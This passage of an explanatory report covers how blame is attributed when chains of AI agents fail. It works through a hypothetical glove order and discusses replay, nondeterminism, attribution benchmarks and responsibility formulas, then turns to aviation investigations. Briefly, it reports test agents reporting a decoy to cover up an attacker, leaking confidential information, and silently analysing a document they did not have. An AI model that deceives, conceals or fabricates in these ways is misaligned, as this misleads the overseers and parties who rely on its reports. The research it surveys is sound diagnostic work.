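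Models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and measured how often two of them gave the same answer when both were wrong. The rate was 97% for two closely related Llama models. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer, the same base architecture or a similar size. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, so the problem may grow as companies adopt better models. These features explained only 34% to 62% of the variation in agreement, and some pairs agreed more than would be expected from their known similarities. The hospital therefore can't guarantee an independent opinion by choosing a model from another developer.

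*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. It suggests overlapping training data and similar training methods and architectures as possible reasons. These correlations are less striking than they look, because each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0, so two forecasters' errors on the same question can't have opposite signs. If half the events happened, two forecasters who independently picked probabilities evenly at random between 0 and 1 would have an error correlation of 0.75.

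A shared cause can also be much smaller than a model. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested whether a model's mistakes on different questions tend to occur together. There was no detectable pattern when the answers were drawn independently, but one appeared when all the questions in one pass shared a random seed (the number that starts a program's random sequence) or the same worked examples in the prompt. If B's operator uses one prompt for all its customers, B could misread several hospitals' orders in the same way, and each hospital's record would show only an isolated mistake.

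Ali also compared 24 models and found that, apart from overall skill, the largest shared pattern was a tendency to choose certain answer letters. This pattern depended on one small model. Agreement between models can therefore come from biases unrelated to the subject being tested.

### What a summary leaves out

Information can also disappear when one agent reports to another. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) asked AI coding products to answer questions from a store of files. Some files made a false claim and lacked a reference that every genuine record had.

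When Claude Code's main agent read the files itself, it pointed out the missing reference in all 180 runs and accepted the false claim once. In another 180 runs, it had to delegate the reading to a sub-agent with a weaker model. The sub-agent's summary kept the warning in only 96 runs, and the main agent accepted the false claim in 75. When both agents used the same model, the main agent never accepted the claim, so delegation alone was not enough to cause the error.

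The main agent accepted the claim in 64% of the runs where the summary lost the warning and in 22% of the runs where the summary kept it. This suggests that the missing warnings caused some of the acceptances, but Wang and Mannby describe their analysis as associational because the study did not randomize which summaries kept the warning. A confounder could explain part of the difference. For example, the sub-agent might have both dropped the warning and presented the false claim more confidently when it found a file hard to understand. With another kind of false record, the summaries lost the warning more often, in 125 of 180 runs, but the main agent accepted the claim in only 13% of those 125 runs. It accepted the claim in 7% of the runs where the warning survived, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

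Wang and Mannby could make this comparison because Claude Code passes on the sub-agent's messages. Codex, the other product they tested, does not expose them. Without those messages, an investigator cannot tell whether the sub-agent dropped a warning or there was never one. In the glove order, a sub-agent of B's might have read "1 case = 10 boxes" in the catalogue and reported only "sold by the case". B would then have sent C the same order it would have sent if the catalogue had never mentioned boxes.

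### What a replay has to restore

To replay B's decision about the gloves, its operator would have to restore:

- the hospital's request and any earlier messages in the conversation
- B's system prompt and the descriptions of its tools
- B's memory as it stood before the order
- the same version of the model, with the same settings
- the catalogue pages and other data that B could reach that day
- the state of B's software, including its place in any sequence of random numbers

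Random numbers are easy to overlook. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 snapshots of a simulated task in which software tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each snapshot five times and let the task continue. They used a fixed script in place of a language model, so any difference had to come from the software. The five runs from each snapshot always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time.

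The snapshots did not include how far the program had got through its random sequence, so every copy resumed from the same wrong place. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that position, all the differences disappeared. A vendor that shows five matching replays has therefore not shown that any of them matches the original run. To show that, it must compare a replay with the original, step by step. Comparing only the final results would have missed the problem in this test, because the script retried failed tools until they worked, so every run ended with the same result.

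Message logs alone are not enough to replay a run. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wanted to rerun failures from the Who&When benchmark. The benchmark's logs are fuller than a hop record but still did not contain enough information, so the researchers ran the tasks again and saved the system's state at each step.

The hospital could send B the same request again, but the conditions would be different. B's memory now contains the disputed order and possibly the complaint about it, and the operator may have edited the system prompt since. The second request might also lead B to buy another 120 boxes of gloves. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) avoids such side effects by using imitation tools, and does not cover tools that act on the real world. B's operator could likewise replace C with an imitation supplier, but the result would depend on how well it matched C.

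B's operator also has the most to lose. It could restore a memory file without the embarrassing entry, and the hospital would have no way to tell. If the operator made a signed hash of B's memory and system prompt at the time of the order and gave it to the hospital, the hospital could detect the change without having seen the contents in advance. However, the operator would have to start making these hashes before any dispute, and a hash cannot restore a deleted file.

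Replay also becomes impossible if nobody has kept the model. AI companies regularly retire old models, and a customer that only rented access has no copy to run. If B used an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, its operator could have kept a copy. Running the retired model's successor tests a different agent. Shah's method counts replacing the model as a change to the run, as it does changing an instruction or a tool's result.

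### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model picks its next word. At a temperature of zero, the software running the model always picks the most probable word, so the same input should give the same output.

In practice, re-running an agent on the same input often doesn't reproduce its output. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) reports an explanation for this from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. Servers process requests from several customers together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the software adds numbers. Computers round their results, so the order can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

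These differences are usually too small to change a word. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured them on several models and types of chip, and found them negligible when a word's probability is close to 0 or 1 and significant when it is between about 0.2 and 0.8. An ambiguous request could lead B's model to give "boxes" and "cases" similar probabilities, and tiny differences are then most likely to change the word. Another customer's request, arriving at the same server at the same moment, might therefore have determined what the hospital ordered. This would be a sixth hidden cause, and B's operator would probably have no record of it.

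Identical outputs are possible, but producing them reduces server capacity. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affects them, and got the same output 1,000 times from one small model. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), this reduced the amount of work the server could handle by about 61.5%. Another project, LLM-42, checks and repairs only the outputs that need to be reproducible, so its overhead depends on how many there are. A vendor could, for example, use it only for large orders.

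Most customers get no such guarantee. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent a hosted model identical requests with the same random seed, and the answers differed in all four pairs they could compare. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeated requests got identical answers. Four pairs is a very small sample, though, and the hosting service may have ignored the seed. Small differences also build up over a long task, because one changed answer alters the next request. When the researchers reran the hosted conversations, 52 of 56 calls had already diverged from the original run, so they could compare only about one call per conversation.

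### Changing one step and running again

Developers with full access can experiment by replaying a failed run. They change one step, let the agents continue from there, and see whether the run now succeeds.

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to label failures automatically. A language model, given the correct answer, proposes a small correction at each step of the failed run, starting from the first, and the system runs again from that point. The earliest step whose correction leads to success is labelled the decisive error. The researchers also planted errors in successful runs. The two methods together produced more than 2,000 labelled failures, which they used to train a small model to find errors by reading logs.

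On Who&When, with the correct answers supplied, the trained model identified the right agent in about 69% of the hand-built system's logs and 70% of the others. It found the right step in 20.7% and 42.9%, respectively. These scores measure how well the model reads logs, since it doesn't rerun anything. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also relay an objection to the labels. Because AgenTracer regenerates the whole run, the steps before the correction may also change, and AgenTracer may then credit the correction with a success that had another cause. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

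*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the result of a rerun to improve the diagnosis. The method picks a suspect step, inserts a correction written for that diagnosis, and reruns the agent. If the outcome changes from failure to success, it uses this as evidence in its final choice of step. It located errors more accurately than other methods using the same auditing model on all four benchmarks in the study, with the largest gains on records of structured tool use. It can work without knowing the correct answer. Lin and colleagues also tested placebo corrections and corrections at the wrong step, which helps to show whether the content of a correction matters or any interruption would have the same effect.

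DoVer tests whether an edit can make a failed run succeed. Because agents often abandon one plan and try another, it divides the run into separate attempts and proposes a theory about what went wrong in each. It then edits the plan, or an instruction from the coordinating agent to another agent, and reruns the attempt three times. A theory counts as confirmed if at least two of the three reruns succeed, and as refuted if the agents carry out the edit in at least two reruns and still make little progress. One refuted theory was that an agent had failed to open a file. The edit told the agent to open it, but the agent had already done so in the original run, and the task failed again.

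These are DoVer's results on three sets of web and research tasks:

| Tasks | Reruns that succeeded | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench, from Who&When | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

On a fourth set, of mathematics problems, 49% of the reruns succeeded. Many results were inconclusive because an agent could not carry out the edited instruction. One agent had no tool for scrolling to the bottom of a web page, so telling it to look there did not test the theory. After Ma and colleagues added that tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could solve three of the previously inconclusive cases.

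Ma and colleagues also found that several different edits could each repair the same failure, which makes it hard to identify a single culprit. The glove order could have gone right if A had written "boxes", if B had asked about the unit, or if C had queried an unusually large order. A replay could confirm that each of these changes would have worked without showing which company should have acted.

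A rescued run may also have succeeded by luck. To account for this, Shah redraws a decision many times without changing anything else and measures how often the run then fails. But redrawing an early decision also redraws every later one, so an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore looks for the last step where a new decision still clearly changes the outcome. In the glove order, redrawing B's choice of unit might prevent the surplus, while redrawing C's acceptance of the order might not.

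Some failures require two mistakes together. Correcting either one prevents the failure, so testing them one at a time makes each seem fully responsible. Shah divides the effect between steps using the Shapley value, which averages each step's contribution over different combinations of steps. In an artificial example where a failure needed two particular errors, the two steps scored 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third step scored about 0. Shah has tested the method only on artificial examples whose causes were known.

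*Before the Fall* compares the chance of failure from partway through a run with the chance from the beginning. Of 25 failed runs by agents using software tools, 13 had a point after which failure became much more likely. In another 5, the agent was already likely to fail at the start, so no later step was to blame. The other 7 gave unstable results.

Replay brought only a small improvement in the tests by Chen and colleagues. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, none of the methods that rerun agents comes with a reported figure for how closely a restored run matches the original when nothing has been changed. A developer who only wants a working repair can do without that figure, but a company accused based on a replay would have good reason to ask for it.

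### The coin that replay cannot see

Suppose B's operator has saved everything except the random draw and can rerun the order as often as it likes. The operator might still be unable to tell whether clearer wording would have prevented this particular mistake.

Let the instruction be 0 if the hospital wrote "12 of the usual gloves" and 1 if it wrote "12 boxes of the usual gloves". An error means that B orders cases. B also tosses a fair coin that lands on 0 or 1 and leaves no trace. Here are two ways in which B might work:

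- Coin only: B makes the error whenever the coin lands on 1, whatever the instruction.
- XOR: B makes the error whenever the coin and the instruction differ. XOR is short for "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two things is true.

| Coin | Coin only, instruction 0 | Coin only, instruction 1 | XOR, instruction 0 | XOR, instruction 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no error | no error | no error | error |
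| 1 | error | error | error | no error |

Each column has an error in one of its two equally likely rows, so B errs 50% of the time with either instruction under either mechanism. A thousand reruns with each instruction would produce about 500 errors per instruction, and even a million would not show which mechanism is at work.

In the actual run, the hospital sent instruction 0 and B made the error, so the coin must have landed on 1. Changing the instruction to 1 means moving along the bottom row. With this clearer wording, B would still have made the error under the coin-only mechanism, but certainly would not have under XOR. The same holds for changing the instruction in any other failed run.

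The coin example is an extreme case, and reruns can reveal more when a change shifts the error rate. Suppose B erred in 90% of reruns with the original wording and 10% with "boxes". Out of every 100 coin tosses, 90 would lead to an error with the original wording, and at most 10 of those would also lead to one with "boxes". The clearer wording would have prevented at least 80 of the 90 errors, or 89%. The hospital could say that the wording probably affected its order, but it couldn't be certain.

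Saving the coin toss would settle the matter, because B's operator could then change the instruction and keep the same toss. Pakhomov and Nijkamp similarly distinguish claims about how often an agent fails, which need repeated runs, from claims about what one particular run would have done, which need an exact replay with the same random numbers. Shah's method supports only the first kind of claim, and Shah notes that keeping the random numbers matched is hard once a change has sent the conversation in a new direction.

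Both mechanisms could occur in the ordinary software that picks a model's words. Suppose the software draws a number between 0 and 1, then goes down a list of possible words, adding up their probabilities until the total passes that number. B's model gives "boxes" 50.1% and "cases" 49.9% with the original wording, and the reverse with the clearer one. If the list is always in alphabetical order, a draw of 0.7 gives "cases" with both wordings, as in the coin-only mechanism. If the most probable word comes first, the same draw gives "cases" with the original wording and "boxes" with the clearer one, as in XOR. Whether clearer wording would have saved the hospital's order could therefore depend on how a programmer chose to sort the list, which doesn't affect how often B makes mistakes.

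## Was the instruction at fault, or the agent that carried it out?

Replays might show that the glove order would have gone right if A had written "boxes", and also if B had asked about the unit. The hospital would then argue that a competent buyer asks, and the procurement company would argue that a competent customer names the unit. More replays can't settle this, because both sides could accept every result and still disagree about what each owed the other. Settling that requires a contract, a trade custom or some other standard of conduct.

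### What to specify and when to ask

A reasonable standard for a delegator is to state whatever the delegate can't find out and could plausibly get wrong. "The usual gloves" may be clear enough if B has filled the same order every month, but careless if the hospital is a new customer.

For the delegate, a simple rule compares the cost of asking with the expected cost of guessing. If B would guess wrong with probability p, a wrong guess costs L and a question costs c, B should ask when

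pL > c

Suppose the 108 surplus boxes cost $5 each, or $540 in total, and B is 80% sure that the hospital means cases. The expected cost of guessing is 0.2 × $540 = $108, far more than the cost of a message. If B is 99.9% sure, the expected cost is 54 cents, and asking would be a nuisance. But an overconfident agent would never ask, so the standard has to use a careful agent's level of doubt.

A2A lets B pause a task and ask A for more input, but it leaves the decision to ask to B. Agents seem to differ in how they handle missing information. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different principals, meaning the people or organisations they represent. When another agent asked them to analyse a document they didn't have, some agents said they didn't have it. Others did the analysis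 from assumptions and never mentioned that the document was missing, much as B did if it guessed the unit.

Delegation can also alter careful instructions. When agents passed on part of a task, they frequently dropped, narrowed or broadened constraints such as price ceilings and approval requirements. Whether an agent contacted another depended mainly on the wording of its task, especially on whether the task named documents that the other agent held. B may therefore have failed to ask because of how A worded the request. Shekkizhar and colleagues relied heavily on automated tagging, and they make claims about which failures occur, not how often.

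An agent can be at fault even when it follows instructions. In some of the tests, a private memo told an agent to cover up the source of a security incident. The agent received proof identifying the attacker's real machine but still reported a decoy, as its principal wanted, which broke the rules of the exercise.

A good outcome doesn't rule out misconduct. In a dispute over a service failure, two agents agreed on a $24,000 settlement that passed all ten outcome checks. The vendor's agent still scored 4 out of 10 for conduct because it had disclosed confidential information about the cause of the failure.

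Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that evaluators should judge each agent against its own principal's instructions and the rules of the exchange. In the glove order, B's principal is the procurement company. If that company told B to buy in cases because they are cheaper to handle, B served its principal well. Whether the company also met its duty to the hospital depends on their contract.

### The runway incursion at Goa

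Aviation has detailed standards for giving and acknowledging instructions, but investigators can still find fault with both the giver and the receiver. On 3 April 2026, an Air India Express Boeing 737 carrying 171 people entered the runway at Goa's Dabolim airport while a navy fighter jet was taking off. Nobody was hurt. ETV Bharat's *AI Express Flight Crew's Lapse Probably Led To Runway Incursion* (2026), where "AI" stands for Air India, describes the final report by India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau.

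The ground controller had told the crew to stop at the holding point and contact the navy's controller there. The controller also said "expect back track", which meant that permission to taxi along the runway to the point where take-off begins would come later. The pilot flying understood the phrase as permission to enter the runway. The captain also made a mistake when repeating the instruction to hold, and the controller didn't correct it.

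The investigators listed the crew's failure to follow instructions and the misread phrase as probable causes, and the unchallenged readback and the second pilot's reliance on the instructor as contributory factors. They found that the crew could have avoided the incident by stopping and contacting the navy's controller, and that the ground controller could have prevented it by insisting on a correct readback. Their recommendations include counselling for the crew, more training for the captain, and a review of easily misread phrases such as "expect backtrack".

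As in the glove dispute, one side used an ambiguous phrase and the other failed to seek clarification. But the controller and the crew had set procedures, so the investigators could compare what each did with what each should have done. The hospital and the procurement company could adopt a similar procedure. Before ordering, B would read back "12 cases, 120 boxes in total", and A would have to confirm or correct it. If A confirmed the wrong amount, the hospital would find it harder to blame B alone. Some agents already do something like this. In tests by Shekkizhar and colleagues, agents that filed consistent contracts first confirmed the terms with each other line by line.

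### Rules for choosing the decisive step

Benchmarks for agent failures need a rule for choosing the step at fault, and different rules can blame different companies for the same order:

| Benchmark | Rule | Blame in the glove order |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When | The earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed | A, if leaving out the unit was a mistake; otherwise B |
| TraceElephant | The earliest point at which failure became inevitable, so a missed check can take the blame | B, or C if C's job included querying unusual orders |
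| MP-Bench | Any step that an expert considers at fault, ranked by how many experts agree | Possibly A, B and C |

Like Who&When, *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) labels each failure with the earliest step whose error ultimately caused it. This rule applies only to actions that someone has already judged to be mistakes, so it isn't a purely causal test. Changing "12" to "12 boxes" would have saved the glove order whether or not A had a duty to name the unit. Zhang and colleagues report that several agents often made mistakes in the same run. Their annotators then had to select the most severe mistakes, a judgment that was sometimes subjective.

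TraceElephant's rule for assigning blame takes account of each agent's role. In an example from Chen and colleagues, one agent invents a fact, and two steps later a verifier that should catch such errors misses it. The rule assigns blame to the verifier, because the run could still have recovered until the verifier missed the error. Formally, a failure becomes inevitable at the first step after which every feasible continuation fails.

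Taken literally, this definition would move blame far down the chain. A language-model agent can produce almost any reply, so the failure can usually still be prevented until the last moment, and C could always have asked whether a hospital really wanted 120 boxes. Chen and colleagues avoid this by blaming an agent for a missed check only if its role explicitly includes checking. The result then depends on role descriptions, which opaque agents from different companies may not share. It may also depend on whether anyone assigned the check at all. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in which an agent went back to a source unprompted to test another agent's factual claim.

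The two rules also give different results for the Goa incursion. Under Who&When's rule, the controller could be at fault for using the ambiguous phrase, if that was a mistake. Under TraceElephant's rule, the crew would probably be at fault, because they could still have stopped at the holding point.

Under all these rules, only agents' steps can be at fault. If a hospital employee typed "12 of the usual gloves" and A merely forwarded it, the employee's message would count as the task, and the blame would have to fall on A or a later agent.

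### When experts disagree

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* introduces MP-Bench, a benchmark that drops the assumption that every failure has one culprit. Its 289 logs come from 121 configurations of agents. Three experts, each with at least five years' experience in AI, independently marked whether each step helped to cause the failure, explained why, and described what the agent should have done instead. The researchers deliberately gave them no guidance on which strategy counted as correct.

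Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. Some of this disagreement is reasonable. In one example, an analyst who expects agents to begin with a web search blames a different step from an analyst who would accept starting with code. Both can read the log correctly and still disagree about what the team should have done.

The 56.1% may reflect oversight as well as reasonable disagreement. The longer logs averaged 33 steps and took each expert about 31 minutes, including the written explanations. At roughly a minute per step, an expert who left a step unmarked may have missed the problem.

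Experts can agree much more often when they share guidance. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators first practised on examples, using common instructions for choosing the point of failure. All three then chose the same point in 73.88% of cases, and at least two did in 95.90%. These figures aren't directly comparable with MP-Bench's 16.2%, because MP-Bench's experts could mark any number of steps. They still suggest that shared guidance helps, but they don't show that the guidance is right, since three people can apply a bad rule consistently.

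Language models also disagree when they judge failures. In *MAESTRO* (2026), about 75% of failures were silent, meaning that the reply looked plausible but was unusable. Models given the same replies, correct answers and definitions of failure still disagreed on the finer details of attribution.

On MP-Bench, repeated runs of one model produced a range of suspects, and combining several models from different companies matched the experts' rankings better than using one. A company that wants to know whether an accusation is open to dispute could therefore ask several models several times, since a single verdict would hide any disagreement. Agreement between models is weaker evidence if they share biases.

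### How often is the specification to blame?

MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, seems to answer this question directly. It sorts failures into 14 types under three headings. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes MAST's early figures, from more than 200 logs of seven agent frameworks: 41.77% of failures were specification issues, 36.94% were misalignment between agents, and 21.30% were problems with checking the work.

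The specification heading, which covers 42% of the failures, includes agents that disobey the task they were given and agents that repeat completed steps. Those are mostly problems of execution, and in the glove dispute they would count against B, not A. The 42% is therefore not the share of failures caused by bad instructions. Later versions of MAST call the heading "system design issues", which is closer to what it contains.

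The shares may not apply to other systems either. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compared MAST with a taxonomy of 65 failure types, built from published research and from problems developers reported on the code-sharing site GitHub. Types with no counterpart in MAST accounted for 63% of the GitHub failures. But even a perfect count of past failures would be weak evidence about one order. If vague instructions caused 42% of failures in general, the hospital's request could still have been clear to any agent that knew its history.

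### The probability of necessity

Reruns provide evidence about a particular instruction. The probability of necessity, or PN, is the probability that a failure which did occur would not have occurred without a given factor. For the vague request, it is

PN = P(no failure with a clear request | the request was vague and the order failed)

Failure rates alone don't determine this probability, as the example of the hidden coin toss showed. They do limit it. Around 2000, the computer scientists Jin Tian and Judea Pearl worked out how far. Suppose B's operator reruns the order many times and assigns the vague or the clear wording at random, so that nothing else differs systematically between the two groups. If p is the failure rate with the vague wording and q is the rate with the clear one, then

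max(0, (p − q)/p) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − q)/p)

Suppose a vague request fails in 30 of every 100 runs and a clear one fails in 10. By the same subtraction as in the earlier example with rates of 90% and 10%, clear wording would have prevented at least 20 of the 30 failures, or 67%. It might have prevented all 30, if the 10 failures with clear wording come from conditions in which the vague request would have succeeded. When a vague request fails, the probability that its vagueness was necessary for the failure is therefore between 67% and 100%.

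| Failure rate, vague request | Failure rate, clear request | Probability that the vagueness was necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 67–100% |
| 30% | 20% | 33–100% |
| 50% | 50% | 0–100% |
| 90% | 50% | 44–56% |

With failure rates of 30% and 20%, the reruns can't show whether the vagueness was more likely than not to have been necessary for the failure. The lower limit on that probability passes 50% only if the vague wording more than doubles the failure rate. The row where both rates are 50% is the coin example.

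If we assume that clear wording never causes a failure that vague wording would have avoided, PN equals the lower limit of the range. At rates of 30% and 20%, PN would be 33%, so the vagueness probably made no difference. The hospital would have a reason to argue for this assumption. B's operator could reply that changing a prompt can affect a language model in unexpected ways, so some orders might fail only with the clear wording.

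The precision of the lower limit also depends on the number of reruns. If 30 of 100 reruns fail with one wording and 10 of 100 fail with the other, the 95% confidence interval for the lower limit runs from about 35% to 83%. With 1,000 reruns of each and the same failure rates, it runs from about 59% to 73%. An investigator who reports "at least 67%" from a small test is claiming too much, even if the reruns recreate the original conditions, which the hospital cannot ensure.

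The same formula can assess B's conduct if we keep the vague request and replace B with a careful delegate, perhaps one that asks when the unit is missing. If the careful delegate fails 5% of the time and B fails 30%, the probability that B's conduct was necessary for the failure is at least (30 − 5)/30, or 83%.

The lower limits of 67% for the request and 83% for B's conduct can add up to 150% because one failure can have two necessary conditions. In at least half of the failures, either a clear request or a careful delegate alone would have prevented the surplus. The figures are not shares of the blame, so it would be wrong to scale them down to sum to 100%.

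The limits also depend on what B is compared with. Comparing B with an ordinary competitor that fails 25% of the time, instead of with the careful delegate, reduces the lower limit for B's conduct from 83% to 17%. The reruns can't determine which standard to use. The hospital would prefer the careful delegate, while B's operator would prefer the ordinary competitor.

A company that explains its own incident also chooses which condition to emphasise. Meta attributed a test incident in August 2026 to a partner's misconfiguration. Such an explanation may be accurate, in that a correct configuration would have prevented the incident, but it doesn't settle whether the system should have behaved safely anyway or whether someone should have checked the partner's settings before the test. Answering those questions requires a standard for what each party had to do.

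### Dividing the blame

Sometimes the parties need shares of responsibility that add up to 100%, for example to split a bill. Several formulas quantify responsibility, but they measure different things.

In 2004, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a degree of responsibility based on how many other things would have to change before a factor made the difference. If that number is k, the degree is

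1/(k + 1)

If a candidate wins a vote 6 to 5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result alone, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the vote is 11 to 0, five others must change sides before any one supporter's vote is decisive, so each has a degree of 1/6.

In the glove order, either a clear request from A or a question from B would have prevented the mistake. A and B both have a degree of 1, so the formula doesn't divide the bill between them. Suppose instead that C's warehouse sends full cases whatever the unit on the order. Preventing the mistake would then require correcting both B's order and the warehouse, so B and C would each have a degree of 1/2.

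Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which depends on what an agent believed before it acted. If B was 80% sure that the hospital meant cases, it saw a 20% chance that its order would cause a surplus, so its degree of blame is 0.2. If B had been certain but wrong, its degree of blame would be zero. To avoid rewarding overconfidence, the parties would again have to ask what B should have believed.

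The Shapley value, which Shah used to divide an effect between steps, does produce shares that add up. Suppose that a careful delegate with a clear request fails 1% of the time, and the other failure rates stay as before:

| | Careful delegate | B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear request | 1% | 10% |
| Vague request | 5% | 30% |

The vague request and B's conduct together raise the failure rate by 29 percentage points. The vague request alone adds 4 points, B's conduct alone adds 9, and the remaining 16 appear only when the two occur together. The Shapley value splits those 16 points equally, so the vague request gets 4 + 8 = 12 points, or 41% of the increase, and B's conduct gets 9 + 8 = 17 points, or 59%.

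The reruns establish the 16 points, but the equal split comes from a fairness principle built into the formula. The hospital could argue that B should bear all 16 because procurement agents exist to sort out vague requests. B's operator could argue that the customer is in the best position to say what it wants. The formula provides no basis for choosing between these arguments.

Another proposal doesn't use evidence about the failure at all. Sun (2026), in *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, assigns accountability weights according to how much authority each agent received. A delegation degree of 0 means that the agent only makes recommendations, and a degree of 1 means that it acts without review. For a chain of k agents with degrees α₁ to αₖ, the weight of agent j is

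wⱼ = α₁ × α₂ × … × αⱼ × (1 − αⱼ₊₁)

The last agent's weight is the product of all the degrees. Suppose A delegates to B with degree 1, B to C with degree 0.8, and C to a warehouse agent with degree 0.5. The weights are:

- B: 1 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.2
- C: 1 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4
- the warehouse agent: 1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

Sun suggests using the weights to identify which agent has the largest share of responsibility for a safety incident. But the weights are the same whether B wrote the wrong unit, C misread a correct order, or the warehouse picked the wrong shelf. A gets a weight of zero, however vague its request was, because it delegated with degree 1. B could also reduce its weight to zero by delegating to C with degree 1, which would reward agents for passing everything on.

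Sun also wrongly states that the weights always sum to one. They sum to the degree of the first delegation, α₁, so if A delegated to B with degree 0.9, the three weights would total 0.9. The missing 0.1 presumably belongs to A, which kept that much of the authority. Sun describes planned tests but reports no experiments in the framework's first version.

Companies could still agree on such weights in advance to split losses, much as business partners agree on shares of a profit. C would then owe 40% because of the contract, even if its agent had done everything right.

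## What do air accident investigators need beyond the flight recorder?

Air accident investigators usually start with a far better record than the hospital has. An airliner's recorders store the crew's conversation and measurements from inside the aircraft, which is roughly like having B's messages and its internal state. Investigators still need evidence from workshops, laboratories and interviews to explain a crash.

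### Recorders and the rules for using them

A flight data recorder stores a stream of measurements, called parameters, such as speed, altitude and the positions of controls. A cockpit voice recorder stores speech and other sounds in the cockpit. Some aircraft carry two devices, while others combine both recorders in one. The memory units are built to survive a crash.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets minimum standards for recorders in Annex 6 to the Chicago Convention, and national regulators turn them into law. Many airliners record far more than the minimum, but some light aircraft don't need a recorder. A helicopter that crashed in northern India on 30 October 2026, killing all six people on board, had no flight recorder because regulations didn't require one at its weight. ETV Bharat's *AAIB Fails To Point Out Definitive Cause* (2026)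 reports that bad weather also kept crews from recovering the rest of the wreckage. Investigators have a cockpit camera, fuel samples and maintenance papers, but their preliminary report gives no definitive cause.

Annex 13 to the same convention covers investigations. The AAIB's *Preliminary Report* (2025) on the crash of Air India flight 171 gives their sole objective as "the prevention of accidents and incidents and not to apportion blame or liability". Courts and regulators deal with blame separately. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) says that investigators try to establish what happened, why it happened, and how to prevent it from happening again. It also says that keeping investigations separate from discipline and lawsuits helps staff speak openly.

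The country where an aircraft was designed and built also takes part. For flight 171, that was the United States, whose National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) sent a representative with advisers from Boeing, the engine maker GE and the US aviation regulator.

### Air India 171

On 12 June 2025, an Air India Boeing 787 crashed into buildings just after leaving Ahmedabad for London. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 people on the ground.

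The aircraft had two combined recorders. The one in the tail was too badly damaged for normal downloading. The forward one had its own backup power supply, and investigators recovered its memory unit in good condition. They mounted it in an identical recorder borrowed from the NTSB and downloaded 49 hours of flight data and two hours of audio. These are the main events, including the distress call:

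| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:08:39 | The aircraft leaves the ground |
| about 08:08:42 | It reaches 180 knots. Immediately afterwards, the two engines' fuel switches go from RUN to CUTOFF, one second apart |
| about 08:08:47 | An emergency turbine starts to supply hydraulic power |
| about 08:08:52 | Engine 1's switch returns to RUN |
| 08:08:56 | Engine 2's switch returns to RUN |
| about 08:09:05 | A pilot makes a Mayday call |
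| 08:09:11 | The recording stops |

On the voice recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other replies that he didn't. The preliminary report doesn't identify the speakers.

This evidence explains why the engines lost power, but not why the switches changed position. The recorded positions would look the same after a deliberate movement or an accidental one, and perhaps also after an electrical fault that produced a false signal. The conversation doesn't settle it either, because the pilot who asked the question may have seen something or may have inferred it from the instruments.

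The Ministry of Civil Aviation (2025) told India's parliament that the preliminary report "does not contain any conclusion". The press has reported leaked claims about the crew, but these are not findings of the investigation. When the claims appeared, India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau said it was too early for definite conclusions, according to The Straits Times' *Air India crash probe enters final stages after cockpit recorder, psychology reviews*.

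The wreckage partly confirmed the recorder's data. Investigators found both fuel switches at RUN and the flap handle at its normal take-off setting, which matched the data. But they found both thrust levers near idle, while the data showed them at take-off power until impact. The crash may have moved the levers, though the preliminary report doesn't explain the difference. An investigator with only the wreckage could have concluded that the pilots had reduced power.

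Maintenance records raised the possibility that a faulty lock had let the fuel switches move by accident. In 2018, the US regulator warned that some Boeing 737s had fuel switches with the locking feature disengaged, and the 787 has switches of a similar design. The regulator didn't consider this an unsafe condition, so the inspections it suggested were optional, and Air India didn't carry them out. The airline had replaced the module containing the switches in 2019 and 2023, for reasons unrelated to the switches, and had no reports of a switch defect since 2023. These records don't rule out a faulty lock, but they aren't evidence that this aircraft had one.

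The investigators have looked for several other kinds of evidence:

- Physical parts: they stored both engines and set other components aside for examination. Fuel from the vehicles and tanks that had supplied the aircraft passed its tests, but they could recover only very small samples from the aircraft itself.
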